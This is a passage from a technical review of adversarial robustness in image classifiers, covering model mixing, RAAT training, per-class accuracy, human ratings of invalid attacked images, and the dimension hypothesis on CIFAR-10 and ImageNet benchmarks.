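Mixing works well if the robust network is confident when it is right, even under attack, and unsure when it is wrong. Suppose it has 60% of the weight and the accurate network has 40%. On an attacked image, the accurate network may give a wrong class a probability of nearly 1. The mixture is still correct if the robust network puts the right class ahead by more than 0.67, since 0.6 × 0.67 is about 0.4. If the robust network gets a clean image wrong by a margin of only 0.3, that margin contributes 0.6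 × 0.3 = 0.18, so an accurate network that is confident and right outweighs it with nearly 0.4. The nonlinear function widens the gap between the robust network's confidence when right and when wrong, and hardly changes its accuracy.

Bai and colleagues took their robust networks from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard. The robust network for CIFAR-10 was probably the modified WideResNet of Peng and colleagues. The table compares the mixture with the leading single networks of the time, an earlier mixture that used a trained "mixing net", and the 2025 vision transformer. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

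| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading robust network in early 2024 | 93.3% / 71.1% | 75.2% / 42.7% |
| Earlier mixture with a mixing net | 95.2% / 68.1% | 85.2% / 38.7% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.2% / 69.7% | 83.1% / 41.8% |
| Vision transformer (2025) | 95.8% / 75.0% | 82.5% / 44.1% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gained almost 8 points of clean accuracy and lost about 1 point of robust accuracy, a much better trade-off than changing the TRADES weight usually gives. On CIFAR-10, it gained 1.9 points and lost 1.4. On ImageNet, it reached 81.5% clean accuracy and 58.5% robust accuracy, with the latter about 1 point below the mid-2024 leader.

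Bunzel says MixedNUTS has the smallest gap in clean accuracy to the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, at 4.27 points. That gap implies a clean accuracy of 95.23%, but this is the earlier mixture's accuracy, and MixedNUTS has 95.19%.

The mixture runs both networks for every prediction, which takes about 500 million parameters in the CIFAR-10 version. The vision transformer has 302 million parameters, does better on both CIFAR-10 measures, and has nearly the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. Mixing is still attractive for a developer who already has a robust network and an accurate one and can't afford a long training run. Any robustness test must attack the combined prediction, since an attack on one network alone may fail against the mixture.

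### Smaller perturbations for fragile images

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and picked out the images that it classified correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Training with much weaker perturbations on these images, or none, left robust accuracy almost unchanged, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations on the other images lowered robust accuracy considerably.

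A likely reason is that the network can't learn to resist perturbations of 8/255 on these images, so the full attack only distorts the boundary between classes. This fits Lee and Chung's finding that about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images were too hard for a ResNet-18 to learn robustly.

Wang and colleagues explain the result differently. They argue that adversarial training forces the network to treat altered versions of an image as identical, although only the label has to stay the same. They would prefer its internal features to change in proportion to the alteration. To encourage this, their method, RAAT, adds a penalty to the loss. The program makes two augmented versions of each image, ẋ and ẍ, attacks each to get ẋ′ and ẍ′, and blends the attacked versions. The penalty is

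$$\ell\Big(f\big(\lambda\dot{x}'+(1-\lambda)\ddot{x}'\big),\ \lambda f(\dot{x})+(1-\lambda)f(\ddot{x})\Big)$$

where λ sets the blend. It is small if the prediction for the blended attacked image matches the same blend of the two unattacked predictions.

The next table compares RAAT with ordinary PGD training, averaged over three runs. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

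| Dataset and network | PGD training | RAAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9% / 46.7% | 83.7% / 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% / 51.0% | 87.5% / 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.6% / 25.0% | 58.5% / 25.7% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.0% / 27.3% | 59.9% / 27.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.3% / 17.1% | 46.8% / 17.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.8% / 20.0% | 49.3% / 21.3% |

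RAAT improved robust accuracy in all six cases without a meaningful loss of clean accuracy, so it improves the trade-off. But its gains are small compared with the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. Bunzel reports a clean accuracy of 93.0% on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary ResNet-18, 10.1 points higher than with PGD training, and RAAT recovers only 0.8 of those points.

Some of this gain may not be specific to RAAT. Cons-AT, an older method that trains the network to make similar predictions on two attacked augmentations of the same image, reached 83.4% clean and 47.7% robust accuracy with the same network on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy matched RAAT's with the ResNet-18 and was nearly a percentage point higher with the WideResNet. When Wang and colleagues added their method to ReBAT, a stronger baseline that averages the network's weights, CIFAR-10 results improved from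 82.1% and 50.7% to 82.8% and 51.7%. None of these networks used generated images, which have improved both accuracies much more.

### Differences between classes

An average drop in clean accuracy can hide much larger drops in individual classes. A 10-point average drop on CIFAR-10 could mean 10 points in every class, or 5 points in eight classes and 30 in the other two. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, describes research that found marked differences between classes in both the clean and robust accuracy of adversarially trained models. It also covers work arguing that adversarial training tends to create such differences. Some researchers tried to reduce them by adjusting each class's weight in the training loss, but this lowered overall performance.

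RobustBench ranks models by their average accuracy, so its scores don't show whether a model does poorly on a particular class. Yang and colleagues also pointed out that a model could misclassify most images in a class with no visible effect on the average if that class makes up a negligible share of the data.

A developer can check whether adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more for some classes than for others by comparing each class's accuracy with that of the same network after ordinary training, since some classes are harder even without adversarial training. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the standard error of a class's accuracy is about 1 percentage point at 85% accuracy. CIFAR-100 has 100 per class, and the standard error is about 4 points at 75% accuracy, so small differences between its classes mean little unless they recur over several training runs.

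## How much of the remaining error belongs to the benchmark

RobustBench counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the image's original label. This is fair as long as people would still give the attacked image that label, but sometimes they wouldn't. Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to label every attacked image that their network, which had 73.71% robust accuracy, got wrong, and judged that more than a quarter of them no longer clearly showed the labelled object.

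### How an attack within the budget can change the picture

Changes of 8 levels are hard to see when they are random, but an attacker can arrange them in a pattern. Suppose a grey bird has a brightness of 120 against a sky of 136. Raising the bird by 8 levels and lowering the sky by 8 puts both at 128, and the bird disappears. Changes of the same size can draw a shape on a plain background that differs from its surroundings by 16 levels. A CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide, so a few dozen altered pixels can remove a leg or add an ear.

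Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image invalid if it no longer shows an object of its labelled class. In one example, AutoAttack altered a test image of a horse so that people took it for something else. The weaker attack used in training made the same image look like a dog, a horse or something in between. Training on such an image teaches the network a doubtful label, which is one proposed cause of robust overfitting.

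Invalid images may make up more of the error as networks become more robust. Faint, noise-like patterns can fool an ordinary network, so the attack doesn't have to change anything that people rely on. A robust network resists most of these patterns, so the attacker has to change shapes and textures instead. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that small alterations computed from robust networks could strongly change which category people saw, while those computed from ordinary networks could not.

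Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images from different classes are at least 54 levels apart. This doesn't rule out invalid images at a budget of 8 levels, because they measured distances between existing photographs, and an altered photograph of a horse can look like a dog without being close to any photograph of a dog.

### Networks that ignore real changes

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied small alterations that change an image's true label but not the network's prediction, the reverse of the usual adversarial example. A robustness benchmark counts this error as a correct answer because it still uses the original label.

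"Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations" reports an experiment in which 40 people labeled MNIST digits that had been altered to look like different digits. One network had a mathematical proof that its robust accuracy was at least 87%, but it agreed with people on only 63% of the altered digits (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of those altered by hand. The proof correctly guaranteed that the network would keep its answers, but the alterations had changed which answers were right.

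The usual MNIST budget is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget, so these percentages don't carry over to CIFAR-10. But the same argument applies wherever invalid images exist. To reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a network would have to classify the altered horse as a horse even though people no longer see one.

### The study of 2,629 images

Bartoldson and colleagues saved the attacked and clean versions of all 2,629 test images that their network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of their team assigned each attacked image to one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4, an AI model that accepts images, served as a fourth rater for the attacked versions.

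The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, and GPT-4 labelled 44%. The people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and each person's dropped by at least 21%.

The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. A single match without high confidence was not enough, because raters sometimes guess correctly. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

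For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label. The team called these "deceptive" and the rest, which showed no clear object, "ambiguous". The table divides the whole test set accordingly.

| Result under attack | Images | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Network correct | 7,371 | 73.71% |
| Network wrong, image valid | 1,902 | 19.02% |
| Network wrong, image deceptive | About 284 | 2.8% |
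| Network wrong, image ambiguous | About 443 | 4.4% |

Invalid images therefore account for 7.27 of the 26.29 points of error, and the network's own mistakes account for the other 19.02. Up to 6.32 of those 19.02 points are mistakes the network also makes without an attack.

Dropping the invalid images leaves 9,273, of which the network classifies 7,371 correctly, or 79.49%. The error rate is then 20.51% instead of 19.02%, because the same 1,902 mistakes are divided by fewer images.

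The team also estimated human accuracy on the whole attacked test set. The average person labeled about 1,675 of the 2,629 images correctly, and the team assumed that people would label the other 7,371 correctly. This gives an accuracy of 90.46%, or 96.46% without the invalid images. The first figure is close to the plateau of about 90% that their scaling formula predicts, but the match only weakly supports either number because both rest on strong assumptions.

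### How reliable the split is

Three people are too few to show how much human judgements vary. They also belonged to the team running the study, so they may have known what result their colleagues expected.

Some images were hard to recognise even before the attack. Human accuracy on the clean versions works out at 85% if the reported 25% drop is relative, or 89% if it is in percentage points. The rule uses only the attacked versions, so the 727 may include images that were already unclear. The labels of those images are still a problem for the benchmark, but the attack didn't cause it.

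The rule can also miss invalid images. Suppose an altered image of a horse looks equally like a horse and a dog, and each of the four raters guesses between the two at random. At least two of them will pick "horse" in 11 cases out of 16, so the rule would count about 69% of such images as valid, or more if a rater who guessed correctly marked high confidence. The true number of invalid images could therefore be higher or lower than 727.

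Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with the human estimate of 90.46%. AutoAttack searched for alterations that fool the network, not ones that fool people. An attack aimed at people might make more images unrecognisable, so the 90.46% is not directly comparable to the network's robust accuracy of 73.71%.

The estimate also depends on the assumption about the 7,371 unrated images. If people mislabelled 2% of them, it would fall to 89.0%. Some of these images might even be invalid, with the network still predicting a label that no longer fits. The study would count those images as successes for both the network and people.

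The 727 images also come from attacks on one network. AutoAttack computes new alterations for each model, so a developer can't subtract 7.27 points from another model's error, or compare 79.49% with an ordinary leaderboard score. To estimate what share of another network's failures are invalid, the developer could show 200 randomly chosen failures to several people who haven't seen the originals. If about 28% are invalid, the standard error from sampling the images is about 3 points.

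### Evidence from other groups

Bartoldson and colleagues put some of their images online as a quiz so that others could add ratings. Evidence from other researchers supports the claim that some images are invalid, but not the figure of 727.

In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes an informal test in which he showed a lecture audience two images altered by at most 8/255 and a short list of classes. Most people mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the attacked classifier had. Because the test used only two selected images and a short list of answers, it shows that such changes can mislead people but not how often they do.

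The note is mainly about a mistake that can look like the same effect. An attack published in 2024 seemed to reduce the accuracy of a classifier that Fort had co-developed to almost zero. But the program started each round from the already altered image instead of the original, so each round could move a colour value by another 8 levels, for a total of 160 after 20 rounds. A developer whose attacked images look wrong should first measure the largest change from the original.

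The ImageNet evidence comes from Gaziv and colleagues, who worked mainly with l2 alterations and a ResNet-50. Their results show that small changes can mislead people on detailed photographs too, but they don't show how many errors at the usual l-infinity budget of 4/255 involve invalid images. The 7-point share measured on CIFAR-10 may be quite wrong for ImageNet, where the budget is smaller and the images are larger.

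### The dimension hypothesis

The 19 points of error on valid images must come from the network. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) proposes that networks confidently assign far too many images to every class. If the images that a network labels "cat" fill nearly the whole space of possible images, every picture of a dog has one of them nearby.

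They studied the set of all images to which a network gives class c a probability above 0.9:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\,|\,x)>0.9\}$$

Here D is the number of colour values, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To draw samples from this set, they started with random noise and changed it step by step to raise the probability of class c, stopping when it passed 0.9. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupied, using the participation ratio:

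$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where λ_j is the variance of the samples along the j-th of D perpendicular directions (the principal components). If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. If one direction has ten times the variance of each of two others, the ratio is only 1.4, because nearly all the variation lies along one line.

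Their second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. For points on a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first in half of all cases. In 20 dimensions, the median difference is only about 3.5%. This method underestimates high dimensions without an enormous number of samples, so its values for networks are lower limits.

| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
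|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | About 10 | About 20 |
| Set for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Sets for the most robust networks | About 250 | At least 150 |

The paper's headline comparison, 3,060 dimensions against about 20, uses two different measures. The participation ratios are 3,060 and 10, so the gap is wider when both numbers use the same measure.

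Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. More robust networks tended to have sets that occupied fewer dimensions and lay farther from random images. They saw the same trend on ImageNet, where the sets for an ordinary ResNet-50 occupied over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions.

The samples also changed. For a network with 43.2% robust accuracy, participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 across the ten classes, and every sample looked like noise. For Peng and colleagues' modified WideResNet, with 71.1% robust accuracy, three classes had ratios between 80 and 140, and their samples included a recognisable deer, dog and horse.

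### Why the correlation does not establish a cause

The sampling method may create part of the correlation. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change to random noise is enough to reach a probability of 0.9. The samples are then almost pure noise, which varies about equally in all 3,072 directions, so the participation ratio must be close to 3,072. A robust network requires larger changes, which replace more of the noise. The measured dimension therefore partly measures how easily small changes to the input change the network's output.

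A test on CLIP, a network that matches images to text, supports the same conclusion. Salvatore and colleagues measured over 135,000 dimensions for the set of images that CLIP matched to "a photo of a bedroom", and about as many for the set it matched to a string of random letters. The measured dimension evidently depended little on the meaning of the text.

The fixed threshold of 0.9 is also stricter for robust networks than for ordinary ones. Ordinary networks often give correctly classified test images a probability of at least 0.95, while robust ones typically give 0.6 to 0.7. The threshold therefore includes most typical predictions from an ordinary network but only unusually confident predictions from a robust one. A lower threshold for robust networks might give higher dimensions.

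The human side of the comparison is also uneven, because the figure of 10 describes only photographs of a class, not every image that people would accept as belonging to it. People would still see a cat after any tiny change to a photograph's 3,072 values, so the set of images they would call cats extends in all 3,072 directions, though only slightly in most of them.

Salvatore and colleagues also offer a simple geometric model in which the set for a class is an ellipsoid. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072. The model shows why more dimensions could bring a set closer. But an attack at 8/255 moves an image a squared distance of at most about 3, so it usually would not reach even the closest ellipsoid in this model.

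None of the 18 networks was trained to occupy fewer dimensions. They differ in size, training data and training length, any of which could affect both robustness and dimension. A stronger test would be to train otherwise identical networks with and without a penalty that lowers the dimension, and check whether the penalty raises AutoAttack accuracy.

### Whether robust networks categorise images as people do

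If robust networks relied on the same features as people, their remaining errors would often look reasonable. Some evidence suggests that the networks partly do rely on those features. Golan and colleagues (2020) made images on which a robust and an ordinary CIFAR-10 network disagreed, and people mostly agreed with the robust one.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) instead compared robust ImageNet networks with each other. They used two convolutional networks and two transformers, with AutoAttack accuracies from 42.2% to 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 images. For each pair of networks, they searched an image generator for pictures that the two confidently assigned to different classes, such as "lion" and "golden retriever". This produced 1,008 images, and sixty people chose between the two classes, with ten judging each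 image.

Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images aimed at it, which is about chance. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so unclear images alone don't explain the networks' low agreement with people. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks did no better than chance.

The design explains part of this result. The two networks always gave opposite answers, so a person who agreed with one disagreed with the other, and the average agreement over the four networks had to be 50%. The result still shows that none of the four was much closer to people than the others. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a network with human-like category boundaries would have reached 85.5% to 87.9% agreement.

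The test of 17 other robust networks is more informative because the images were not chosen to fool those particular networks. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The 14-point gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs, since the test images were chosen to fool similar networks.

Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree more with people. With so few networks, a correlation has to be close to 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a moderate one.

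These results are compatible with the deceptive CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of the training images, and many of the deceptive images lay well outside that range. A network can therefore make a human-like mistake on a slightly altered photograph and still, farther from the training images, draw its class boundaries where people would not.

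### Other norms and larger budgets

Robust accuracy is also weak evidence about attacks outside the norm and budget used in the test. Perfect robustness at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 guarantees robustness to l2 changes only up to a length of 0.031, about a sixteenth of the usual l2 budget, because a longer change could shift one colour value by more than 8 levels. Conversely, robustness at an l2 budget of 0.5 guarantees l-infinity robustness only up to 2.3 levels. Researchers have to measure any protection beyond these limits separately for each network.

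In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) examined what successful attacks change at larger budgets. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starting weights. An alteration that fools only the attacked copy probably exploits a quirk of that copy's weights, while one that also changes the other copies' predictions probably alters a feature that helps predict the class in the training data.

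Small-budget attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 often relied on such quirks. Adversarial training protected well against them, but the trained network's robustness broke down at larger budgets. At 32/255, four times the usual budget, most of the successful attacks changed features that all the copies used. On SVHN, this happened at 16/255.

Crawford and colleagues compared networks with one another, not with people, so their method can't establish whether an altered image is still valid. At 32/255, an attacker can erase a brightness difference of 64 levels, a quarter of the full range. Invalid images are probably much more common at that budget than at 8/255, so low robust accuracy there would be harder to blame on the network.
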